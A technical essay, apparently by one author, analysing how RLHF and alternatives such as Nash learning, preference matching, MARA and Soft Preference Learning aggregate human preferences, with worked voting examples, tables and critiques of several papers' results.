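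RLHF fails this test. Red beats green by five votes to none and gets two votes against blue, for a total of seven. Blue gets three votes in each of its two contests, for a total of six. Red therefore has the higher Borda score and the higher reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, lists this failure among the known defects it traces from Borda to RLHF.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give only the vote totals. The last three columns below come from solving the fitting equations numerically, assuming that each pair of answers is compared equally often and that the starting model gives every answer the same probability.

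| Colour | Share who rank it first | Votes won | Fitted reward | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 60% | 6 | 1.24 | 38% | 4.5% |
| Red | 40% | 7 | 1.55 | 51% | 95.5% |
| Green | 0% | 2 | 0 | 11% | under 0.0001% |

The reward gap between red and blue is only 0.305, but at β = 0.1 the policy favours red by 21 to 1. The reversal happens because of green. Everyone prefers red to green, but only 60 percent prefer blue to green, and a single scale of rewards can fit both results only by raising red. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58 percent of people prefer red to blue, when 60 percent actually prefer blue. Setting β to 1 no longer gives a proportional policy, since red still leads and green, which is nobody's favourite, gets 11 percent.

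Without green, blue would win the vote 60–40, and the policy at β = 0.1 would answer blue 98 percent of the time. Adding green, which nobody ranks first, makes the policy answer red almost every time. The choice between red and blue therefore depends on more than how people compare those two, which violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Whether red leads also depends on how often raters see green. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for answers that appear in the comparisons at unequal rates, in which case the Borda score weights each rival by its frequency. If red and blue appear equally often, red leads only when green makes up more than a fifth of the answers that raters see. Developers usually take those answers from the model itself, so how often it produces a weak answer could determine which of two good answers scores higher.

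Maura-Rivero and colleagues think red is the wrong result because a majority wants blue. But red is everyone's first or second choice, while two people in five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding broad acceptability, which favours compromises over divisive answers, and they report the standard complaint that it also favours bland ones. The example does not settle which colour should win, but by the standard of proportionality, 95.5 percent for a colour with a 40 percent share is a large distortion either way.

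Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda also rewards tactical voting. Suppose the three supporters of blue pretend to prefer green to red. Blue keeps its six votes, green rises to five and red drops to four. At β = 0.1, the policy would then give blue 93 percent of the time instead of 4.5 percent. Raters would need to coordinate and guess everyone else's votes. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but an organised group might.

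Maura-Rivero and colleagues also ran the example on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They drew 2,048 comparisons from simulated voters, trained a reward model on them, and optimised the language model against it with the KL coefficient set to zero. The trained policy produced red almost every time. When green was removed from the list, the same procedure produced blue. Without a KL penalty, one colour was bound to take nearly all the probability. The useful finding is that the choice of colour followed the Borda order in a real network trained on sampled votes. The answers were single words and the experiment had one prompt per list of colours, so it is a check on the theory but is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen in practice.

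A third run used three voters whose preferences form a cycle, so that red, green and blue have equal Borda scores. After RLHF, the model chose green almost every time. The ideal rewards are equal, so sampling error determined the winner. With about 680 comparisons per pair, that error typically separates two fitted rewards by about 0.06. A penalty with β = 0.1 would have limited the effect on the odds to a factor of 1.8, but with β = 0.01 the factor would exceed 300.

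### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training towards a different voting rule, the *maximal lottery*. The margin of one answer over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. One lottery beats another if answers drawn from the first have a positive average margin over answers drawn from the second. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats. It is also an optimal strategy in a two-player game where each player picks an answer and receives its margin over the other player's answer as the payoff.

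In the five-voter example, blue has a margin of 0.2 over each of the other colours, so the maximal lottery always selects blue, as it would any Condorcet winner. This respects the majority, but with only two answers it is even less proportional than RLHF. If the vote is 51–49, the maximal lottery selects the majority's answer 100 percent of the time.

The lottery mixes answers only when majority preferences form a cycle. In the 23 ballots from the first section, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A, B and C get weights of 3, 7 and 1. The RLHF column again comes from solving the fitting equations, with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities.

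| Answer | Share who rank it first | RLHF policy | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 3% | 27% |
| B | 39% | 35% | 64% |
| C | 26% | 62% | 9% |

RLHF most often produces C, the answer that the fewest people rank first. The maximal lottery produces C at about a third of its population share and over-produces B instead.

*Nash learning from human feedback* turns this rule into a training method. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to another. Two policies compete to produce the answer that people prefer, and training looks for the equilibrium, a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is the maximal lottery, as long as people who are indifferent choose at random. In their experiments, Gemma trained with a self-play method of this family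 answered "blue" almost every time in the five-voter case and named each colour about a third of the time in the cycle. The comparison with RLHF was uneven, however, because the self-play method used the vote percentages directly from the dataset, while RLHF relied on a learned reward model. A tenth of each self-play batch was also a uniform sample of the three colours, to help with training.

Supporters of Nash learning sometimes say it preserves diversity. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example of three groups of nearly equal size, each with its own preferred answer. Reward maximisation picks a single answer, while the Nash equilibrium gives the three answers probabilities of 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 − ε, where ε measures how unequal the groups are. If ε is 0.02, these are about 34, 34 and 31 percent. The equilibrium also shifts smoothly as the groups change size,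 whereas the reward-maximising answer can jump.

That example depends on the cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that the equilibrium gives positive probability only to answers in a top group, each of which beats every answer outside the group by majority vote. If the group has one member, that answer gets all the probability. Even an answer in a cycle can get none. In one cycle of four answers, three get a third each and the fourth gets nothing. A minority's answer can therefore keep some probability when majority preferences form a cycle, whatever the size of the minority.

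These results are for Nash learning without a KL penalty. Halpern and colleagues note that developers normally add one, which changes the picture considerably. At the equilibrium, each policy is the best reply to the other, and the best reply has the same form as the RLHF optimum with a win probability in place of the reward:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π)/β)

With two answers, the win probabilities of y and y′ differ by p − ½. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, an 80–20 vote at β = 0.1 leads the trained model to give the majority's answer 95 percent of the time, against 99.9999 percent under RLHF. At β = 0.25, a 60–40 vote gives 60 percent and an 80–20 vote gives 77 percent, both close to proportional. In the five-voter example at β = 0.1, the equation gives blue 64 percent, red 31 percent and green 5 percent. The match with the population shares of 60, 40 and 0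 is partly luck, and at β = 0.01 blue rises above 99.9 percent. The result is gentler than RLHF's because a win probability can never exceed one, while a reward gap can grow without limit as the vote becomes more lopsided. Kim and colleagues use neither method, and a later section covers their rule for proportional shares.

### Duplicate answers

The list of answers that raters see may contain several near-copies of one answer, and Borda counts each copy as a separate rival. Suppose the five-voter example also includes three paraphrases of blue that everyone regards as equivalent to the original. Red now faces four opponents that beat it 60–40, and the advantage it got from green counts for less, so blue takes the lead. At β = 0.1, with a starting model that still gives each colour a third of the time, blue's total rises from 4.5 percent to about 66 percent, even though no voter's preferences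 have changed.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit has this weakness for near-copies as well as exact ones. They also ran a test with the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward. When near-copies were added to the data, descriptions about art came first. The test covered only reward models, but at a small β, changing which answer has the highest reward can change nearly every reply.

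To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies then share a single weight. With this change, adding the copies left the average rewards for the three topics roughly the same. However, someone has to choose a numerical measure of how similar two texts are. Procaccia and colleagues also caution that they built the Paris case to expose the problem and do not know how common the problem is in real datasets.

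Maximal lotteries handle exact copies of an answer well, since the copies share the original's probability. But under this rule too, a near-copy can change the result when the vote between two views is close, according to Halpern and colleagues. Suppose A beats B by 50.1 to 49.9, so the lottery always gives A. Suppose a rewording, A′, is then added that beats A by 55 to 45 on style but loses to B by 50.1 to 49.9. The three form a cycle, and B's probability rises from zero to 96 percent because the margin between the two versions of A is by far the largest.

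### Majority-vote labels

Everything so far assumes that the reward model learns from the actual vote shares, but many developers first replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label. Blue then beats both red and green outright, and red beats green outright, so blue gets the highest reward. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that fitting Bradley–Terry to such labels ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. This is *Copeland's rule*, and it always puts a Condorcet winner first.

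After flattening, a 51–49 vote and a 99–1 vote produce the same label. With a small penalty on large rewards (a coefficient of 0.01 on half the sum of their squares), the fitted gap between two answers is about 3.9 in both cases. Without flattening, a 51–49 vote would give a gap of 0.04. Even at β = 1, where the policy would otherwise be proportional, flattened labels make it give the answer preferred by 51 percent 98 percent of the time. Flattening fixes the failure to pick the majority's favourite, but it makes majority amplification worse. It also does not help when majority preferences form a cycle. In the 23-ballot example, each of the three answers wins one contest, so their rewards are equal and training does not change their relative probabilities.

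Xiao and colleagues use this result to defend ordinary RLHF. They argue that it works so well despite failing such basic tests because developers usually pay for only one rating per pair of answers, which makes each label all or nothing, as if it had already been flattened. They prove that under this condition the standard fit puts the Condorcet winner first if there is one, and recovers the whole majority ranking if the majorities are consistent. They concede that this is "largely incidental" and comes from the cost of ratings, and they advise developers who collect several votes per pair to flatten them deliberately.

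The proof is sound, but its "majority" on each pair is a single voter's label. In the five-voter example, suppose each pair is labelled by a voter drawn independently at random. Red always beats green, so it wins both its contests whenever it beats blue, which happens with probability 0.4. Blue wins both of its contests with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The remaining 24 percent of the time, the labels form a cycle. Red is therefore the recorded winner more often than blue, even though blue is the true Condorcet winner. If a single voter ranks the whole list, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, the recorded winner is that person's favourite, which is blue 60 percent of the time and red 40 percent.

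Both calculations treat each prompt separately. The more a reward model pools labels from similar prompts, the more it averages the draws. On average, red wins 1.4 contests, blue 1.2 and green 0.4, which is the Borda count again. The defence works best for a reward model that memorises each label separately, which few developers would want.

### Which answer training over-produces

At the usual small values of β, training over-produces the answer with the highest Borda score against the rivals raters saw, unless the starting model hardly ever gives that answer. With two answers, or under Plackett–Luce, this is also the most popular answer, so the effect is correctly called majority amplification. With flattened labels, the answer with the highest Borda score is the one that wins the most majority contests.

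The trained policy can also favour an answer that is nobody's first choice. Suppose again that the public splits evenly between A and B, with C as everybody's second choice, and that we add an answer D that everyone ranks just below C. A and B each win half of their comparisons on average. C ties with A and with B but beats D unanimously, so its Borda score is two thirds. C's reward is then about 0.53 higher than A's and B's, and at β = 0.1 training turns an evenly balanced starting model into a policy that gives C 99 percent of the time. A proportional policy would never give C. Many people might be happier with C than with a coin toss between A and B, so the departure from proportionality is not necessarily a harm. It is less reassuring that C's advantage depends entirely on D. If raters never see D, the other three rewards are equal and the policy gives C exactly as often as the starting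 model did.

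## The starting model's own bias and preference matching

The starting model determines the mix of answers when rewards are equal, as in the last example. It also affects the mix when rewards differ, even with a perfect reward model and β = 1. In that case, with two answers, the policy's odds are the vote's odds multiplied by the starting model's odds.

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer y to y′, and the starting model gives y 90 percent of the time. The odds of y over y′ are 7 to 3 in the vote and 9 to 1 in the starting model. Their product is 21 to 1, so the policy gives y 95 percent of the time. If the starting model instead gives y′ 90 percent of the time, the product is 7 to 27, and the policy gives y only 21 percent of the time even though most people prefer it.

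| How often the starting model gives the majority's answer | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.9998% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.998% |
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 21% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 2% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 32% |

Jiancong Xiao, Weijie Su and Qi Long analysed this bias in a paper first posted in May 2024 and later published, according to the University of Pennsylvania, in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. In the extreme case, which they call *preference collapse*, the policy's probability for an answer approaches zero as the starting model's does, however many people prefer that answer. They worry mainly about minority opinions, but the lower rows of the table show that the majority's answer can disappear in the same way.

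A small β largely overrides the starting model but amplifies the majority. At an intermediate β, the starting model's bias and this amplification can cancel. With a 70–30 vote and a starting model that gives the majority's answer 10 percent of the time, the policy is evenly split at β = 0.39 and exactly proportional at β = 0.28. The right β depends on both the vote and the starting model, so it differs from prompt to prompt, and sometimes none exists. If the starting model gives the majority's answer 90 percent of the time, even an infinitely strong penalty leaves the policy at 90 percent, and any weaker penalty pushes it higher.

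Korbak and colleagues interpret KL-penalised training as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Under this interpretation, the starting model's influence is reasonable because a prior should affect the result. That influence makes sense for grammar and relevance, which the starting model has learned a great deal about from text. It makes less sense for opinions if the goal is to match a population, because the vote already shows what that population thinks.

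### Other measures of distance

Could a different penalty avoid the problem? The KL divergence is one of a family called *f-divergences*. Each takes the ratio u = π(y)/π_ref(y) for every answer y, applies a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages the results over answers sampled from the starting model. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence.

No member of the family removes the starting model's bias. If people split 50–50 between two answers, the two rewards are equal, so every policy earns the same average reward. The penalty alone then determines which policy is best, and it is lowest when the policy copies the starting model. A starting model that splits 90–10 therefore stays at 90–10, whatever f and β are.

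When the vote is not tied, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The starting model's probability still multiplies everything. Xiao, Su and Long add that the alternatives are worse in one respect. With the KL penalty, an even starting model and β = 1 reproduce the vote exactly, and no other f-divergence does so in general.

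One alternative is the *forward* KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which swaps the two distributions and corresponds to f(u) = −log u. It is reputed to spread probability over more answers. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimal policy, π(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward. With a 70–30 vote and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often, this policy gives the majority's answer 68 percent of the time at β = 1 and 94 percent at β = 0.1, compared with 70 percent and 99.98 percent under the usual penalty. Forward KL leaves the minority's answer more probability at small β because that answer's share falls roughly in proportion to β. The starting model's bias remains, though. If the starting model gives the majority's answer 10 percent of the time, the policy at β = 1 gives it 27 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent under the usual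 penalty.

### The regulariser that matches the reward model

Xiao, Su and Long instead start from the policy they want and work backwards to the objective. Their target is a *preference-matching* policy, whose probabilities equal the choice probabilities that the rewards imply under the Plackett–Luce model:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(z))

where the sum runs over all answers z. They want this only for prompts that have no single correct answer. The task is to find a function R, called a regulariser, such that the policy that maximises the average of r(y) + R(π(y)) is the target.

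At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing, so the following expression has the same value for every answer:

r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y) · R′(π(y))

At the target, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting that and rearranging gives

R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant

The constant depends on the rewards for the prompt, which a general-purpose regulariser cannot know in advance. Differentiating removes it:

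π · R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

The first two terms are the second derivative of π · R(π). Integrating twice and dividing by π therefore gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

Neither constant affects the result. C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's score, and with k possible answers the average of C₂/π is k · C₂ for every policy. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the *Shannon entropy* of the policy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The solution is therefore to maximise average reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly one on the entropy. Any other weight would rescale the rewards, much as β does.

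If the vote is 70–30 for y over y′ and the reward of y′ is zero, the reward of y is 0.847. A policy that always gives y scores 0.847, and one that tosses a coin between the two answers scores 1.117. A policy that gives y 70 percent of the time scores 1.204, the maximum. The calculation does not use the starting model's probabilities.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes an identity that shows how this objective relates to ordinary RLHF:

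−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π + average of log π_ref(y)

The first term on the right rewards variety, and the second rewards answers that already have high probability under the starting model. At β = 1, preference matching keeps the first term and drops the second. This is equivalent to ordinary RLHF with a starting model that gives every possible string the same probability.

### Why it failed on text

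Nearly every possible string is gibberish. Xiao, Su and Long tried their objective on two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, and measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. On OPT-1.3B it was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Llama-2-7B did much better, at 7.15 compared with 5.48 after ordinary RLHF, but its sample outputs include a sentence repeated word for word and a long run of the word "thank".

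The paper suggests that the cause is the number of possible strings. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. Suppose a million of them are sensible and all score higher than the rest by the same amount. That gap would have to be about 94 points for the sensible strings to receive even half of the probability. The public reward model in the Amazon recipe described earlier separated chosen from rejected answers by an average of 4 to 7 points. Reward models are also trained on little gibberish, so their scores for it may mean very little. This explains random text better than it explains repetition, which an entropy bonus ought to discourage, so the optimisation probably went wrong too.

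The paper's solution, *conditional* preference matching, uses the starting model to decide which answers are plausible. If π_ref(y) is at least a threshold α, the answer gets the entropy term, −log π(y). If it is below α, the answer gets the usual KL term with β = 1, −log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). At the optimum, a plausible answer has weight exp(r(y)) and an implausible one has weight π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)). Two plausible answers therefore appear in exactly the ratio that the reward model implies, while gibberish stays rare because its π_ref is tiny. The paper proves that the matching holds within the plausible set however that set is chosen, but acknowledges that its own way of choosing the set is somewhat arbitrary.

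The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which are far too high for whole answers. At most three answers to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.3 or more, and a typical answer of 100 tokens at a perplexity of 5 has a probability of about 10^−70. The code almost certainly applies the threshold to each token separately, since RLHF software usually calculates the penalty token by token. An answer would then still be penalized for each unusual token it contains. If two sensible answers received different total penalties, their probabilities would not match the reward model's ratio, so the theorem would not cover the method tested.

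### What the experiments measured

The experiments used a version of HH-RLHF with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples. A fifth of the data went to the initial fine-tuning, two fifths to the reward model and two fifths to the reinforcement learning. For each test prompt, the experiments compared how the policy and the reward model each divided their probability between two generated answers. The measure is the average KL divergence of the policy's split from the reward model's, so zero would mean a perfect match.

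| Model and β | Ordinary RLHF | Conditional matching, best threshold | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 26% |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 19% |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |

Conditional matching did better than ordinary RLHF in every row and at all three thresholds. The paper's summary gives an improvement of 29 to 41 percent, based on the most favourable β for each model.

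Rows with different values of β are not comparable, because the authors divide the reward by β and also use this scaled reward in the yardstick. At β = 0.1, a policy therefore scores well by matching the reward model's odds raised to the tenth power. If the reward model predicts a 70–30 vote, the target for the majority answer is 99.98 percent. The best-known OPT result, a drop from 1.16 to 0.68, comes from this setting. Only the β = 1 rows test whether a policy matches the votes that the reward model predicts.

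Even there, the match is poor. If a policy puts nearly all of its probability on one of the two answers, a divergence of 1.57 means the reward model predicts that only about 21 percent of people prefer that answer. An even split between the two answers would have a divergence of just 0.09 when the reward model predicts 70–30, and 0.51 when it predicts 90–10. The paper's plots show many prompts on which the reward model is far from certain, so an even split would probably have had a lower divergence than any of the trained Llama models at β = 1.

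The scores are this high partly because two long strings can differ enormously in probability even when they express the same opinion. Xiao, Su and Long found that the starting model usually gives one of two sampled answers nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They present this as evidence that preference collapse happens in practice, but say the cause of the imbalance is unclear and may be length. At a perplexity of 5, a 100-token answer is about 10^14 times as likely as a 120-token answer. The odds between two strings are therefore a very poor measure of how often a model expresses each opinion. Measuring that would require sampling many answers and counting how many express each opinion.

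The trained models also changed in ways that raise doubts about the method. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254, close to an apparent limit of 256. The entropy of a whole answer adds up over its tokens, so an entropy bonus rewards longer answers. Yet measured entropy, which the method is supposed to increase, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The paper suggests that the threshold concentrates the model on likely responses.

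Matching preferences over strings would not match preferences over views either. Suppose people split 70–30 between two views and have no preference among wordings of the same view. If there are ten times as many plausible ways to express the minority's view, a policy that matches the reward model on every string expresses the majority's view only 19 percent of the time. Preference matching removes the starting model's bias but introduces another, which depends on how many phrasings each view has.

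All of these experiments compare the policy with the reward model, so none of them shows whether the policy matches people's preferences. Matching the reward model is the same as matching people's preferences only if the Plackett–Luce assumption holds. In the five-voter example from the previous section, perfect preference matching still puts red ahead of blue, even though blue is the majority's favourite.

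### When every good answer earns the same reward

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) considers training in which an automatic checker gives every correct answer the same reward. Equal rewards preserve the starting model's ratios between correct answers at any β, so a correct answer that the starting model rarely gives stays rare compared with the other correct answers. The same is true with forward KL. If the starting model strongly favours one correct answ, the ideal policy does too, and perfect optimisation would lead to a collapsed model.

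*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The two results are compatible, although they appear to conflict. The proof shows only that the optimal policy gives some probability to every answer the starting model could give, and one reply in a million would meet that condition.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct. Across several β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The theory explains only part of this result. It predicts that the ratio between 1 and 2 should stay where it began, so it cannot explain why some runs settled on 2. Chance probably matters during training, because if a number happens to come up more often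 in one batch, training reinforces it more and it comes up more often in the next.

Their fix, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), changes the reward of every answer above a chosen quality cutoff. It takes as its anchor z the good answer that the starting model finds most likely, and gives every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The second term gives a bonus to answers that are unlikely under the starting model. In the formula for the optimal policy, this bonus exactly cancels π_ref(y), so all the good answers get the same probability. In the number task, many MARA runs gave 1 and 2 about equally often while keeping the right format.

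Another experiment in the same paper trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model and measured how many functionally different answers it gave to creative questions. The forward-KL version of MARA averaged 4.62, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model. The difference from GRPO is a little under two standard errors. On a measure of variety in meaning, MARA did no better than GRPO, and both scored below the untrained model.

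MARA is designed to make good answers equally likely, not proportional to preferences. If both answers pass the cutoff, its target policy is 50–50 whether the vote was 51–49 or 99–1. A small change would make it match preferences instead. If each answer kept its own reward r(y) in place of r(z) and received a bonus of −β · log π_ref(y), the optimal policy would be proportional to exp(r(y)/β), which at β = 1 is the preference-matching policy. Applying this change to every string would bring back the problem with gibberish, so the method would still need some kind of cutoff.

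*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by the policy's current probability of giving it. If training maximised the average of r(y)/π(y), the probabilities would cancel and every policy would score the same, so each update has to treat 1/π(y) as a fixed multiplier. Rare answers then get a larger push than common ones with the same reward. Probabilities stop changing once r(y)/π(y) is the same for every answer, which makes the policy proportional to the reward. If the rewards were the population shares, say 0.7 and 0.3, the policy would settle at 70–30 from any starting model that sometimes gives each answer. Fitted Bradley–Terry rewards are on a log scale and can be negative, so they would first need to be exponentiated. Adding a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model, with a strength that depends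 on β.

### Why a game cannot match the votes exactly

Nash learning without a penalty has no reference policy, but it still isn't guaranteed to produce the preference-matching policy. Its payoff is the share of people who prefer the policy's answer to the opponent's. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a wider class of games, where the payoff can be any function Ψ of that share. They prove that no smooth Ψ that a model could learn from comparisons guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to a target such as the preference-matching policy, even when the votes fit Bradley–Terry perfectly.

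One obstacle to preference matching is its conflict with majority rule. Under Bradley–Terry, the answer with the highest reward is a Condorcet winner because it beats every other answer head to head. Any game that always selects Condorcet winners therefore gives that answer every time. Shi and colleagues show that a game does this exactly when the payoff Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(½) for every share t above one half and less than Ψ(½) for every share below it. Any payoff that rises with the share satisfies this condition.

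A game needs a more unusual payoff if its equilibrium policy is to give each answer in proportion to its votes. With two answers, Ψ(t) = −(t − ½)²/t works, where t is the share of voters who prefer the policy's answer to its opponent's, or ½ if the answers are the same. In a 70–30 vote, the policy scores 0 if it gives the same answer as its opponent, loses 0.057 if it gives the popular answer against the unpopular one, and loses 0.133 if it gives the unpopular answer against the popular one. The only equilibrium policy gives the popular answer 70 percent of the time.

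With three answers, no payoff Ψ makes the policy with the target shares the unique equilibrium for every choice of shares. We can set Ψ(½) to zero, because adding a constant to every payoff does not change the equilibria. A policy that uses all three answers can be the unique equilibrium only if it earns the same average payoff whichever answer the opponent gives. If the target shares are 40, 20 and 40 percent, the policy earns 0.2 · Ψ(⅓) when the opponent gives the first answer and 0.8 · Ψ(⅔) when the opponent gives the second, so Ψ(⅓) must be four times Ψ(⅔). If the shares are 25, 50 and 25 percent, it earns 0.5 · Ψ(⅔) and 0.5 · Ψ(⅓) respectively, so Ψ(⅓) and Ψ(⅔) must be equal. Both conditions hold only if the two values are zero. The same argument with other shares shows that Ψ must be constant, and then every policy is an equilibrium.

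This impossibility applies to games without a regulariser. If Bradley–Terry holds and the payoff is the log-odds of the vote, giving each player an entropy bonus with a weight of one makes the preference-matching policy each player's best reply, which restores the exact match.

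## Soft Preference Learning: a separate control for diversity

Ordinary RLHF already contains an entropy bonus like the one that restores the exact match in that game. The KL penalty splits into the two terms from the previous section:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, and H(π, π_ref) is the *cross-entropy*, the average of −log π_ref(y) over the answers that the policy gives. Both have the weight β, so a developer who lowers β to let the policy move away from the starting model also cuts the payment for variety. *Soft Preference Learning* (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the entropy a weight of its own, τ (they write it α). Training then seeks the policy that maximises

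average reward + τ · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

Setting τ equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. Setting τ to 1 and β to 0 gives the preference-matching objective from the previous section, which produced gibberish.

### The optimum and the loss

Written out, the objective is the average, over the policy's answers, of

r(y) + β · log π_ref(y) − τ · log π(y)

Let q(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/τ) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective then equals τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ q), and by the same argument as for RLHF the best policy is q. With two answers, exp(r) is proportional to the vote share, so

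π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/τ) · p^(1/τ)

The appendix of Slocum and colleagues has a mistaken minus sign in front of β · log π_ref(y). Taken literally, it would reward answers that are unlikely under the starting model and would put −β/τ in the exponent. The error runs through several lines of the derivation, but the final formula has the right sign. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024) found the same split independently in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, and their signs are correct throughout.

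In log-odds, the optimum is

log [π(y)/π(y′)] = (β/τ) · { log [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] + (1/β) · log [p/(1 − p)] }

The expression in braces is the log-odds of the ordinary RLHF policy given by the two-answer theorem. SPL divides it by τ/β, which Slocum and colleagues call the *global temperature*. Ordinary RLHF would produce the same policy with a penalty of strength τ and a flattened starting model whose probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/τ).

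Solving the formula for the reward, as in DPO, gives τ · log π(y) − β · log π_ref(y) plus a constant. The loss for a comparison that y won against y′ is then

−log σ( τ · log [π(y)/π(y′)] − β · log [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] )

The only difference from DPO is that τ replaces β in the first term, so a developer can adopt the method by changing one coefficient.

### Is the policy proportional at τ = 1?

Slocum and colleagues state that τ = 1 recovers proportional representation. In their formal result, the reference policy still acts as a prior, but they omit this qualification when they describe the result in words. At τ = 1 the formula gives π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^β · p, which is proportional to p only if the reference policy gives both answers equally often.

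The table shows the optimum at β = 0.1, the value used in nearly all of the paper's experiments. The two middle columns assume a starting model with no preference between answers. The last column shows how much of a 100-to-1 starting preference remains.

| τ | Global temperature τ/β | 60–40 vote | 80–20 vote | Remaining tilt from 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (RLHF) | 1 | 98.3% | 99.9999% | 100 |
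| 0.11 | 1.1 | 97.6% | 99.9997% | 66 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 96.7% | 99.999% | 46 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 88% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 73% | 97% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 60% | 80% | 1.6 |

A tilt of 1.6 is small compared with what ordinary RLHF would leave at β = 1, but it isn't negligible. When people are split 50–50, the policy gives the answer the starting model favours 61 percent of the time. If 70 percent of people prefer an answer, the policy gives it 79 percent of the time when the starting model favours it by 100 to 1, and 60 percent of the time when the starting model favours its rival by 100 to 1.

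These figures treat each answer as a single string. When a model can word a view in many ways, flattening the starting model brings back some of the bias that affected preference matching. Suppose the starting model expresses two views equally often, but the minority's view has ten times as many wordings, and the wordings within each view are equally likely. With a 70–30 vote, τ = 1 and β = 0.1, the trained policy expresses the majority's view only 23 percent of the time, close to the 19 percent under pure preference matching. Ordinary RLHF at β = 1 would give exactly 70 percent, because it doesn't flatten the starting model, so the number of wordings doesn't change the weight each view starts with.

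A smaller β reduces the starting model's influence on opinions and grammar equally, since both enter through the same π_ref. A developer who wants proportional views in fluent prose would like to remove the influence on opinions but keep the influence on grammar, which a single exponent can't do.

### Scaling whole answers or single tokens

Developers can already make a finished model more varied by raising its *temperature*, t. At every token, this method raises each of the model's next-token probabilities to the power 1/t and rescales them to sum to one. SPL's global temperature instead applies the power to the probability of the complete answer and rescales once. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two procedures give the same result.

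Suppose a model answers the inequality question in two words. The first is "raise" 60 percent of the time and "cut" 40 percent. After "raise" it writes "wages" 70 percent of the time and "benefits" 30 percent, and after "cut" it always writes "taxes". At a temperature of 2, both methods take square roots, but of different probabilities.

| Answer | Original | Temperature 2, token by token | Temperature 2, whole answer |
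|---|---|---|---|
| Raise wages | 42% | 33% | 38% |
| Cut taxes | 40% | 45% | 37% |
| Raise benefits | 18% | 22% | 25% |

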